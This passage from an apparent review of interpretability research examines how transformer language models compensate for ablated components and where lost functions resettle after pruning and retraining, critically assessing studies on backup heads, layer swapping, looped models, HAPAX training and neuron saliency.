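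The alignment predicts how components rank, but not the value of γ. Because it has no sign, it cannot distinguish counterweights from relays, so finding out whether a component compensates for the loss or adds to it still requires an intervention.

Alignment also predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.86. This is partly because γ is one of the two terms that make up the intact contribution in the straight-line law. Recalculating γ without any data from the intact model still gave correlations of 0.43 to 0.83, but the weights may still identify directions that matter to the verdict in general, rather than specifically those that respond to an ablation.

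The measure also misses any influence that travels through attention patterns. For the indirect object circuit, Ahmad and colleagues therefore compared what the name movers write with the weights that later heads use for queries, keys and values. Across the ten later heads in their version of the circuit, alignment with the query weights correlated strongly with the size of γ (rank correlation 0.82). The correlations for keys and values were about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues, who found that the name movers influence later heads by changing where they attend.

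### A map of every possible connection

The same kind of calculation can cover a whole model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* scores every pair of components in which one writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

One component writes through the matrix W, another reads through the matrix R, and the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. Elhage and colleagues introduced the score C for pairs of attention heads. For two neurons, it reduces to the absolute cosine similarity that Ahmad and colleagues later used. The map extends the score to neurons, the token embeddings and the final vocabulary directions, and takes 15 seconds to compute for the 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small.

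If the writing and reading directions were unrelated, the average of C² would be one divided by the width of the stream. In the seven trained models mapped, between 70% and 89% of head connections were more than two standard deviations above or below this baseline. A connection stronger than chance is therefore poor evidence that one head will respond to the loss of another. The paper then compared each connection between heads in GPT-2 small with others of the same type and separation in depth, and found 1,051 exceptional connections out of 28,512.

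An algorithm that looks for densely connected groups then divided the heads into five groups. One of them, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's induction heads and two of the three name movers. Replacing the outputs of these 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's benefit from repeated random text. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, and doing it to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%.

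The group identified from the weights therefore matters much more as a whole than its best-known members, the induction heads, do. The paper describes the other 25 heads as redundant machinery because each has little effect by itself. But the experiment does not show that they compensate for the induction heads, since some may supply information that the induction heads use. Ablating the 25 with the induction heads present, and again with them removed, would help distinguish these roles.

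The map also led to a much narrower intervention. The paper looked for directions in the residual stream that many heads use, and chose the two most closely tied to token position. Removing these two directions before every layer and again before the output eliminated between 82% and 96% of the copying benefit in six models, while removing two random directions had almost no effect. Because the removal is repeated, later components cannot restore the signal along those directions. The intervention was not selective, since it also raised the loss on ordinary text by between 1.3 and 9.7 nats, a large increase for a language model.

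All of this shows which components could communicate, not which ones do on a given prompt. There is some evidence that the connections are used. In GPT-2 small, neuron pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 had a median activity correlation of 0.31 on natural text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

### Why no single predictor is enough

The success of weight alignment is consistent with the proof by Gong and colleagues that measurements of the intact model can miss a backup. Their proof covers measurements of the candidate alone, whereas alignment relates the candidate to the component to be ablated. Shared activity with the name movers also relates two components, which is how it could score 0.93 on the intact model. The proof also shows only that an undetectable backup can exist, so other backups may still be detectable.

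Alignment might also miss the backup in the OR example. B has the same activation whether or not P is present, so it need not read anything that P writes, and the alignment between them could be zero. The redundancy arises where the model combines their outputs. Co-ablation would still find B, because ablating B has an effect only after P is gone.

Co-ablation has a different weakness. Suppose a counterweight subtracts 0.7 from the answer while the primary component is present and nothing once the primary component is ablated. Ablating the counterweight changes the answer by 0.7 in the intact model and by zero after the primary component is ablated. Because this effect shrinks, co-ablation ranks the counterweight near the bottom, even though the counterweight offsets 0.7 of the loss when it stops subtracting.

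Head 10.7, the strongest counterweight Ahmad and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, behaves much like this. Gong and colleagues count its appearance in the direct-contribution ranking as an error, which is reasonable if the goal is to find heads that replace the name movers. But a forecast of how much of the logit difference will remain has to include the head.

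## How the ability to compensate arises in training

Language models are normally trained to predict the next token with every component working, so training doesn't directly reward them for predicting well when a component is missing. Dropout is an exception, because the model has to make its predictions with random parts switched off. Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as the origin of the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

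### What dropout can explain

Dropout cannot be the general cause, because self-repair also occurs in models trained without it, such as Pythia and the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied. Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without dropout, and even these formed several induction heads with overlapping roles.

Dropout might still increase the amount of redundancy. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed whole layers one at a time from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, and the GPT-2 models coped better. The researchers suspect this is partly because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout. But a GPT-2 layer also has fewer parameters, so removing one takes away less of the model. The two families also differ in number of layers, and Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel. Lad and colleagues say they cannot separate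 these causes. To isolate the effect of dropout, they would have needed to train two models that differ only in dropout, which they did not do.

A more recent experiment, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), has a similar problem. Garg and Beck trained small attention-only transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then overwrote some of the numbers in new sequences. The larger model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the sequence was wrong. Garg and Beck call this recovery spontaneous because the training sequences were all clean. But they used a dropout rate of 0.1, so the models were trained with damaged internal signals. The study also damaged inputs rather than removing components, and recovery from the two may involve different mechanisms.

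### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream contains an estimate of the final prediction, and that each layer reduces the remaining error. If an ablation leaves a larger error, later layers have more to correct.

In an invented example, the right token should have a logit of 8, and each of four layers closes half of the remaining gap.

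| Layer | Adds, intact model | Logit so far | Adds, layer 2 removed | Logit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 7 |

Layer 2 contributes 2 directly to the final logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, so self-repair is 1.5. Layers 3 and 4 produce this repair by applying the same rule as before to a larger gap, which doesn't require any layer to detect the damage or hold capacity in reserve.

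In Rushing and Nanda's description of the process for attention heads, an early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first head that can do the task does it and writes a second signal that the task is complete, which keeps later heads from repeating the work. If that head is ablated, the second signal is missing, so a later head does the task.

Some of their evidence fits this account. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names on ordinary text even when nothing is ablated, so they are not purely a reserve. They also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

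Rushing and Nanda also looked for a signal that a task is complete. They took the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, tripled it, and added it to the head's own input. The head's direct effect fell, as expected if its output indicates that the task is complete. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output, and some responded in a mixture of both ways.

Other observations count against the hypothesis. Models do not seem to compensate when induction heads or previous token heads are ablated, though this is only Rushing and Nanda's informal impression. They suggest that these heads may do work so basic that the model has dedicated heads for it. Some circuits also need several steps in a fixed order. For example, S-inhibition heads use the output of earlier heads. The model cannot easily redo such a sequence if few layers remain.

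### Deleting, swapping and reordering layers

If every layer worked like the layers in the example, their order would not matter, and a copy of one could replace another. Researchers have tested both predictions on trained models without retraining them.

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, then tested the models on a million tokens of text. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, but deleting or moving the first layer left them almost unable to predict the next token. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, which every later layer depends on. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but did little harm in GPT-2.

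Between these extremes, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. A layer can therefore still be useful one position earlier or later than usual, as iterative inference predicts.

Lad and colleagues also converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, as if the network ended there. These predictions moved very little towards the final one in the first half of the network and made most of their progress in the second half, where many neurons directly promote or suppress particular tokens. The idea that each layer improves the prediction therefore describes the later layers much better than the early ones, which seem to build up information about the text instead.

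They attribute the robustness to the residual stream, which they say encourages training to build many short, partly independent paths that jointly determine the output. When one path is missing, the others can still produce the right output without changing what they contribute, whereas iterative inference requires later layers to respond. Accuracy after a deletion cannot distinguish the two explanations, because it does not show whether any later layer changed its output.

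In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made more drastic changes to the middle layers of Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They tested the altered models on science questions, common-sense questions, word prediction and mathematical word problems.

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| Skip them | Gradual decline as more layers are skipped |
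| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | Much worse than skipping, soon close to guessing |
| Run all of them on the same input and average the results | Better than skipping |
| Run them in reverse order | Better than averaging |
| Run them in random order | Better than reverse order |
| Average them, then feed the result back through, three passes in all | Least harm |

The failure of the copies rules out the simplest version of iterative inference. The middle layers do different jobs, and no single layer can correct every kind of error. Repeating one layer many times may also push the residual stream into states that later layers did not receive in training, which would explain why repeating a layer was worse than leaving the layers out.

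The benefit of repeated passes supports a weaker version of the claim. When the layers run in parallel, none can respond to what the others write. Feeding their averaged output back through them lets them respond, and performance improves. Sun and colleagues compare the layers to painters who share a canvas, where one who specialises in wheels is more likely to add them after another has painted a car.

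Nearly every change reduced performance most on mathematical word problems and science reasoning questions, and running the layers in parallel was especially harmful to the mathematics. When a function depends on several steps in order, later layers probably have less opportunity to make up for a missing step.

### A second pass through the same layers

Looped transformers allow a more direct test. They run the same layers several times within one forward pass, so the weights that computed something in one loop can compute it again in the next. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times.

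For each concept, researchers calculated the direction in the residual stream that most affects whether the model later produces the corresponding word. They removed a concept by subtracting the part of the stream that lies along its direction. On questions that Ouro normally answered correctly, they removed the concept the question was about.

Doing this in the second loop alone left all 42 answers correct, but doing it in every loop from the second onwards left only 71% correct. The later loops had evidently been restoring the concept when they were left unaltered.

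Ouro usually could not recover from a wider ablation. Wang and Reid removed the ten concept directions that best described the stream at each point, again in the second loop only, and 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. Removing ten directions for random words left at least 87% of answers intact, so the damage depended on what the directions represented.

Ouro does not receive the prompt again at the start of each loop, so the third loop can use only what the ablation left. Removing one direction probably leaves enough related information to reconstruct the concept, but removing ten does not. If so, an experiment that removes a single direction can greatly underestimate how much the model depends on that part of its computation.

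Wang and Reid observed the restoration by replacing one concept with another instead of deleting it. Replacing the concept in loops two to four changed the answer to match the new concept in 38% of trials, compared with 21% when they replaced it in loop two alone. When the replacement in loop two alone failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of that loop but fell to 44th by the end of the fourth, and the original answer returned to first place.

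An intervention can also fail without restoration. Replacing the concept in the fourth loop alone succeeded in 25% of trials, although no later loop could undo the change. By then the original answer already ranked first, and the change was too weak to displace it.

The second looped model, Huginn, runs a block of four layers 16 times in these experiments and receives the encoded prompt again at every repeat. It depends heavily on this repeated input. When Wang and Reid reduced the input to a quarter of its strength for only the last four repeats, the model's prediction changed on all eight test prompts. When they substituted another prompt's encoding partway through, the answer changed to fit the new prompt in all 30 cases.

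Huginn can recompute what an ablation removes if enough repeats remain. Removing ten directions near the end left none of 28 answers correct, while removing them a few repeats earlier left 27 correct. Ouro got most of its answers wrong after losing ten directions, even with two full loops still to run. Huginn may recover better because it receives the prompt again at each repeat and Ouro does not, but Wang and Reid point out that the two models were also trained differently. Settling the question would require models trained to differ only in whether they receive the prompt again.

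### Blocking induction heads while a model learns

Interventions on a finished model cannot show why its redundancy formed. Singh and colleagues intervened during training and found that any one of eight induction heads could learn their matching task alone, which raises the question of why the full model developed several.

One explanation for the ability to compensate is that extra heads let a model reduce its error sooner during training, and they remain afterwards even though one head would have been enough. A model with only Head 3 active learned the task later than the full model, but adding any one of the other heads nearly closed the gap. This kind of redundancy can develop without any training pressure to survive damage.

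The heads' contributions also add up. When Singh and colleagues switched the heads on one after another in the finished model, from strongest to weakest, the error fell with each addition, whether or not they included Head 3.

The first layer's three previous token heads were also redundant. When the researchers removed them one at a time, only one seemed to matter much, but each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads when the other two were removed.

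Singh and colleagues considered whether the weaker heads had formed to correct Head 3's mistakes, which would resemble iterative inference spread over training time, but they found mixed evidence and drew no conclusion. Head 3 alone failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. The other heads also tended to do worse on these sequences than on the rest, so the sequences may just be hard. But when the researchers gave every head perfect attention, so that only the copying step could fail, most of Head 3's errors involved two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5, which formed later, copied those two labels almost perfectly.

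They also used clamping, which holds chosen activations at fixed values throughout training. In one experiment they fixed a single head's attention and left the other heads free. When the head attended equally to both labels, it was useless, and the model learned the task with other heads. When it attended only to the wrong label, the model learned to copy both labels and then subtract the wrong one. Blocking the usual solution can therefore move a function to other heads or change how the model computes it. This shows what a tiny model can learn under such constraints, but a model trained normally may not contain the alternative.

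Clamping can also correct a misleading correlation. Researchers often track an internal measure across saved checkpoints, and if it rises just as the model's error drops, they may infer that one caused the other. Singh and colleagues measured copying this way by giving each checkpoint perfect attention, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But when they supplied perfect attention from the start of training, the model learned to copy early and smoothly. Copying had improved late in normal training because it is of little use until the model can find the right item to copy. The checkpoint measure could not show that this interaction between the parts caused the sudden jump.

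### Removing the reward for copying

Induction heads form at about the same time as a sharp drop in a language model's error, which led some researchers to propose that they are the basis of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* by removing the reward for copying. They trained two billion-parameter language models, one normally and one with a method they call HAPAX.

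HAPAX excludes a token from the training score if it and the token before it have already appeared together in the text. If a passage mentions "the red door" and later "the red gate", the second "red" does not count towards the score, but "gate" does. The model still receives every token as input. The rule excluded 31.7% of tokens.

The method removes the reward for copying and also discourages it. When a token has appeared before, only continuations that did not follow it earlier count toward the loss, so copying an earlier continuation is always wrong. The HAPAX model became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on.

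The HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's. It also did worse on 17 of 28 tasks whose answer appears in the prompt and better on 2, with no statistically significant difference on the other 9.

Results were more even on tasks that require the model to produce its own answer. The HAPAX model did better than the normal model on 13 of the 21 tasks where the two differed significantly, including four translation tasks. Across the 26 tasks other than translation, its average accuracy was 24.3%, against 25.7% for the normal model, but accuracy on individual tasks changed greatly in both directions.

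| Task, with five examples in the prompt | Normal model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Give the capitalized first letter of a word | 38.5% | 68.6% |
| Put a verb into the past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Classify the sentiment of a text | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| Classify the topic of a news story | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Name a musician's instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

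The losses are largest on tasks with few possible answers. The instrument task has only four, so the right one often appears among the examples and the normal model can copy it. Şahin and colleagues repeated the tests with examples that never contained the right answer. Of the 21 tasks that then showed a significant difference, the HAPAX model was better on 20. They take this as evidence of stronger abstract learning. But copying an answer from the examples is always wrong in that version, which favours a model trained not to copy.

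The experiment casts doubt on a common measure of in-context learning, which subtracts a model's error at the 500th token from its error at the 50th. A higher value means the model makes better use of a long context, and the value jumps when induction heads form. The HAPAX model's value was negative and kept falling, even though the model could still learn many tasks from examples. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the HAPAX model scored slightly higher than the normal one, and its score rose gradually. The jump in the usual measure therefore seems to reflect copying more than a general ability to learn from context.

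HAPAX provides more limited evidence about redundancy. It shows that many in-context abilities can develop while copying is weak, but those abilities may never have depended on induction heads, so the result does not show that other components took over work that induction heads do in a normal model. The HAPAX model also kept about a third of the normal model's accuracy on random repetition, so it cannot show what would happen without any induction heads.

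Some heads in the HAPAX model still attended like induction heads. The ten that did so most strongly averaged 40% on a measure of this attention, compared with 61% in the normal model. But when Şahin and colleagues ablated these ten heads one at a time, they found that six had been lowering the probability of the repeated token, so attention patterns alone would have given the wrong impression of what those six did.

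To find out why the pattern still formed, the researchers took the normal model at step 5,000. Its fifth layer already copied information about previous tokens, but induction heads had not yet appeared in that layer or earlier ones. They inserted the fifth layer's output into the same model before any training. Some heads in later layers, whose weights were still random, immediately began to attend slightly more like induction heads, and the highest score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Every head that scored above 0.10 was among the five strongest in the fully trained model.

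Random starting weights may therefore partly determine which heads take on a function. In the HAPAX model, two of the three strongest heads had also responded to the inserted signal. But the two models started from the same random weights, so this overlap is not independent confirmation.

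## Where functions settle when a pruned model is retrained

Şahin and colleagues' experiment suggested that random starting weights partly determine which heads take on a function. If a developer instead prunes (permanently removes) part of a trained model and then trains the rest, what the remaining components already do could influence where a lost function goes. The function might return to its old location, spread over many components or settle in a new place.

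Lo and colleagues claim that a function settles in earlier layers when a pruned model is retrained. The collapse and recovery of DistilBERT was one of their experiments. They also pruned and retrained DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, and tracked which neurons responded to location names during the process. All three models are small. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and DistilGPT2 has 82 million. Lo and colleagues list GPT-2 at 1.5 billion, but their results cover only 12 layers, which matches GPT-2 small rather than the 48-layer version with 1.5 billion parameters.

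### Ranking neurons by concept

Lo and colleagues first fine-tuned each model for three epochs to recognise names in news text. They then ran it on sentences in which every token had a label for its meaning, and calculated a score for each neuron:

score = |mean activation on location names − mean activation on other tokens|

They sorted all the model's neurons by this score and divided the list into groups of 100. They gave each group a saliency between 0 and 1 based on its position, with 1 for the top group. They then pruned the top half of the list, retrained the model for eight epochs, and repeated the ranking as retraining went on.

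The neuron numbering implies that a neuron here is one of the 768 values a layer outputs at each token position, not a unit inside an MLP layer. The embedding counts as layer 0, so DistilBERT has seven layers and 5,376 neurons.

### How completely the ability came back

The table gives the F1 score for recognising all kinds of names, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
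|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Pruned | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Retrained, 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Retrained, 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| Retrained, 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| Retrained, 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Losing half of its neurons seems to have disabled DistilBERT for the whole task, whichever concept guided the choice of neurons. In one run, pruning the location neurons lowered the F1 score for location names from 0.959 to 0.049 and the score for all names from 0.936 to 0.028. Pruning the neurons for names of people instead lowered the score for all names to 0.037.

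In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did over four times as much damage as pruning the location neurons. Lo and colleagues consider this unsurprising because random neurons probably don't represent coherent concepts. But it is a problem for their premise that the top half of the ranking contained the neurons that mattered most. They report no random comparison for DistilBERT, so the collapse there doesn't show that the ranking found its most important neurons either.

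DistilGPT2 also performed better after retraining than it had before pruning, under both kinds of pruning. Lo and colleagues suggest that relearning may improve performance. A simpler explanation is that the intact model had trained on the task for only three epochs, and the retrained one had eight more. Giving an intact copy the same extra training would have distinguished between these explanations.

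### Did the concept move to earlier layers?

For each layer, Lo and colleagues report the percentage of neurons with a saliency above 0.5. They describe these as percentages of the unpruned neurons in that layer, but every column adds up to 100%, so the figures must show how the model's salient neurons are divided among the layers.

A layer can have few salient neurons simply because it has few neurons left. Lo and colleagues pruned half of the list, roughly the neurons with a saliency above 0.5, so each layer's share of the salient neurons in the intact model also indicates how many neurons it lost. In DistilBERT, layer 6 had 22.08% of the salient neurons. If it also had 22.08% of the 2,688 pruned neurons, it lost about 594 of its 768 and kept about 174. By the same estimate, layer 4 kept about 405. The middle column of the next table gives this estimate for every layer.

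| DistilBERT layer | Share of salient neurons, intact | Share of surviving neurons after pruning (estimate) | Share of salient neurons, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 16% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 10% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6% | 9.0% |

The peak does move from layer 6 to layer 4, as Lo and colleagues say. But layers 5 and 6 have about a quarter of the salient neurons, even though they have only about a sixth of the surviving ones. Relative to their size, the last three layers all regained more than their share of salient neurons, and layer 5 regained the most. Mean saliency in the retrained model was also still highest in layers 5 and 6. After two epochs of retraining, the five most salient neurons were all in those two layers, judging by their index numbers.

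The concept therefore seems to have returned mainly to surviving late neurons, while the middle layers supplied more of the total because they had more neurons left. Even so, a developer who monitored only layer 6 after retraining would miss about nine-tenths of the salient neurons.

The GPT-2 results give less support for a move to earlier layers. In the intact model, the share of salient neurons rose steadily from 5.6% in layer 1 to 11.4% in layer 11. After retraining, it was almost even across those layers, at between 6.0% and 9.7% in each. The combined share of layers 9 to 11 fell from 32.9% to 23.1%, but by the same estimate they had only about 13% of the surviving neurons. The share in layer 12, the last layer, rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, the opposite of a move to earlier layers.

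The results for DistilGPT2 appear to contain an error. According to the column labels, the last layer's share of salient neurons fell from 25.8% to 7.8% after the location neurons were removed. But in the random-pruning experiment, that share is only 7.0% in the intact model and rises to 28.3% after pruning and retraining. Lo and colleagues probably swapped the two columns in the location experiment.

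The arithmetic supports this. In the random-pruning table, the intact model's percentages are multiples of 1/2,700 and the retrained model's are multiples of 1/1,300, as expected if about half the neurons count as salient and pruning halves the number available. In the location table, however, the column labelled as the intact model has the smaller total. If the columns are swapped, the last layer's share rose from 7.8% to 25.8%, and the shares of layers 2 to 5 all fell. Of the three models, only DistilBERT would then show the shift that the paper is known for.

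Even the last layer's gain may not mean the concept moved there. The score uses raw activations, so it favours layers with large outputs. Software for GPT-2 models usually records the last layer's output after the final normalization, which keeps its scale steady. If pruning shrinks the earlier layers' outputs, the last layer rises in the ranking without representing places any better. Random pruning produced the same rise, which fits this explanation.

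### A neuron can gain saliency without changing

Saliency is a rank, so pruning other neurons can change a neuron's saliency even if its weights and responses stay the same. For example, a neuron with a saliency of 0.4 for location names responds to them less strongly than 60% of the neurons in the intact model. After the top half of the ranking is pruned, only 10% of the original neurons still rank above it. These make up a fifth of the surviving neurons, so its saliency rises to 0.8.

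Part of the increase in the middle layers must come from this. A better comparison would track the raw difference in activation, or rank the surviving neurons immediately after pruning and again after retraining. Lo and colleagues also did not ablate the newly salient neurons. A neuron's response to place names is weak evidence that it carries the ability, since several heads in the HAPAX model that attended like induction heads turned out to oppose copying.

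There is good evidence that some neurons did change, because the tokens that most activated them were different after retraining, and a change in rank cannot cause that. For neuron 4606 in DistilBERT, these tokens included "106", "Homer" and "Says" before pruning, and "Aires", "Lumpur" and "Hampshire" after two epochs of retraining. Another neuron's top tokens changed from "Nafta" and "WTO" to "Ghana" and "Normandy".

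### Were the pruned neurons really gone?

Lo and colleagues set the weights of the pruned neurons to zero once, by multiplying the weight matrix by a mask of zeros and ones. They do not state whether they held those weights at zero during retraining. If they did not, the original neurons could have relearned the concept, and other neurons would not have needed to take it over.

Two details suggest that the pruned neurons stayed inactive. Lo and colleagues mark them as inactive on all real tokens in a diagram of the model after eight epochs of retraining, and the halved totals in DistilGPT2 seem to show that the new ranking excluded them. But the abstract refers to tracking saliency and similarity "in pruned neurons during retraining", and the pseudocode compares a neuron with its earlier state only if that neuron had been pruned. The concept probably returned in other neurons, but the paper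 leaves this unclear.

### Do similar neurons take over?

Lo and colleagues propose that some neurons are "primed" to relearn a concept because they already represented something similar. If so, a developer could predict before pruning which neurons are likely to relearn it.

They tested it by measuring how much each neuron's role had changed. For each neuron, they took the five tokens that activated it most before pruning and the five that activated it most after retraining. They converted the tokens to Word2Vec embeddings, which place words with related meanings close together, and averaged each set. The neuron's concept similarity is the cosine similarity of the two averages, and they treated anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

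A high similarity score means that the neuron prefers similar words to before. If it also responds strongly to location names after retraining, it probably responded to something related all along. In DistilBERT, the neurons with high saliency after retraining did tend to have high similarity. Neuron 4148, for example, originally preferred "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top tokens included "Damascus" and "Venezuelan", and after eight it preferred "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". It had taken on words related to places and kept part of its old role. Lo and colleagues conclude that relearning makes neurons more polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

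The evidence is much weaker elsewhere. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 regardless of their saliency, so high similarity was a poor predictor of which neurons would respond to locations. In the DistilBERT experiment on names of people, the averages by layer show the opposite relationship. The layers that responded most to the relearned concept were the ones whose neurons had changed their preferences most. Mean similarity after retraining fell from 0.925 in layer 0 to 0.107 in layer 5 and 0.043 in layer 6, and those last two layers had the highest mean saliency, at 0.797 and 0.872.

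The ranking problem affects this test too. If a neuron responded moderately to place names and never changed, the pruning alone would raise its saliency, and its similarity would be near 1. It would therefore look like a primed neuron that had taken over.

Lo and colleagues note that both measures vary widely among the neurons that score high on both, and that the relationship between the two is unclear. They say only that concepts tend to move to neurons with similar earlier roles. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they limited the experiments to named entity recognition and wrote that the findings suggest such blending of old and new concepts, having earlier claimed that the findings demonstrate it.

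The study's similarity measure requires the retrained model, so it describes the neurons that took over a pruned concept but does not predict them. A test of prediction would rank the surviving neurons before retraining by how close the words that most activate them are to the concept, then count how many of the top-ranked neurons took over after retraining.

### Circuits that training corrupts but does not remove

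If the original components are still available, a function tends to return to them. Chhabra and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small. Instead of pruning the indirect object circuit, they damaged it by fine-tuning the model on 6,360 sentences with wrong endings, then fine-tuned the model again with correct endings.

In one set of sentences, a random name replaced the right answer. After three epochs, the model still gave "Mary" a slightly higher logit (21.70) than "Elizabeth" (21.40) on a test sentence about John and Mary. The name movers no longer copied the right name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which now turned attention away from both names.

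In the other set, the repeated name replaced the right answer, so the model learned to say that John gave the drink to John. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 within five epochs. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers now opposed it. Most of the changes were in heads already in the circuit, although at least one head outside it, 8.11, also began copying the wrong name.

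Retraining on correct sentences restored the ability in both cases. The original heads resumed their roles, more strongly than before, and a few additional heads did the same jobs. The circuits that Chhabra and colleagues identified in the two recovered models accounted for 95% and 96% of the full model's logit difference. They found the same pattern on a second task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year.

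In this test, unlike that of Lo and colleagues, no component was missing. The corrupting training had redirected the heads without erasing what they had learned in pretraining, so restoring them probably took smaller weight changes than building the function elsewhere. The result suggests that an ability trained away without removing its components is likely to reappear in the same place, so a developer would at least know where to look.

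Ordinary training on the task also strengthened the existing circuit much more than it relocated the circuit. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the intact model on correct sentences for up to 100 epochs and measured how much of the circuit's logit difference depended on heads newly added to the circuit.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Logit difference of the circuit | Part due to newly added heads |
|---|---|---|
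| 1 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The new heads supplied about a fifth of the total at first and less than 2% after 100 epochs, even though the circuit kept gaining heads. But heads in the original circuit did change roles. When backup head 10.10 became a name mover, its direct contribution to the task rose from 0.4 to 1.8. A backup head in one version of a model can thus be a main contributor in the next, and a list of primary components made before fine-tuning would leave it out.

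Fine-tuning also increased self-repair. When Chhabra and colleagues ablated name mover 9.9 at successive stages of fine-tuning, the model recovered steadily more until the pattern of recovery changed abruptly. They suspect that dropout and the additional heads are responsible, but describe the result as preliminary.

### Stable layers and changing heads

Larger models show similar stability at the level of whole layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B and four of Llama-3.1-8B. One version of each had only its original training. The others were trained further to follow instructions, to imitate a stronger reasoning model, or to earn rewards for correct answers. The researchers zeroed one layer at a time and tested each model on two sets of mathematical problems.

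The same layers mattered in every version. Removing layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%. The pattern held for both easy and hard problems. On trivia questions, no single layer was critical, and the largest drop was between 10% and 30%.

The function of these layers is less clear. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluently and set out the right steps to a problem about reading speed, but it calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 made a similar error, giving 20/8 as 4. Two sample answers are weak evidence, but they suggest the layers may be essential for arithmetic and not for reasoning in general.

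Whole-layer ablation also cannot detect movement inside a layer. If a calculation moved from one attention head in layer 23 to another head in the same layer, removing the layer would do the same damage before and after the move. Nepal and colleagues separated attention from MLP layers in the instruction-tuned models and found that the loss at Llama's layer 18 came almost entirely from the MLP, but they did not examine individual heads or neurons.

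Heads do seem to change. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, mapped circuits before and after several kinds of post-training. It identified heads that are active in the post-trained model's circuit but absent from the original one, and attributed much of the effect of post-training to them. The two findings are compatible, since a layer can stay important while different heads inside it perform the function. Neither study removed anything before the training, so the ability did not have to move elsewhere in the model.

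A setback during ordinary pretraining is a closer parallel to relearning. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows how Pythia models learn to match verbs to their subjects. The models usually learn the behavior before the mechanism becomes concentrated in fewer neurons. In two unusual training runs, the mechanism later spread out again. In one run, the model kept the ability and the mechanism became concentrated a second time. In the other, the model lost much of the ability and relearned it, but training ended before the mechanism had become concentrated again. If pruned models behave the same way, a function that has just returned could be spread over more neurons than the original, which would make it harder to find and remove.

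### Retraining larger pruned models

Very few studies have pruned a larger model, retrained it and then mapped where the function went. Most recent work includes only some of these steps.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged and then retrained OLMoE-1B-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each of its 16 layers, a router sends every token to 8 of 64 experts, which are small MLPs. The researchers identified the experts most important for grammar or for meaning and overwrote their weights with random values to simulate the language disorder aphasia. They then froze the damaged experts and trained the intact ones on everyday conversations, which restored part of the lost ability.

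Because Lo and colleagues froze the damaged experts, those experts could not relearn anything, and the recovered ability must depend on other parts of the model. Test scores alone are not enough to determine which parts, or whether a few experts took over or many each contributed a little. The damaged experts also kept producing random output, so some of the recovery may have come from other experts learning to counteract that noise.

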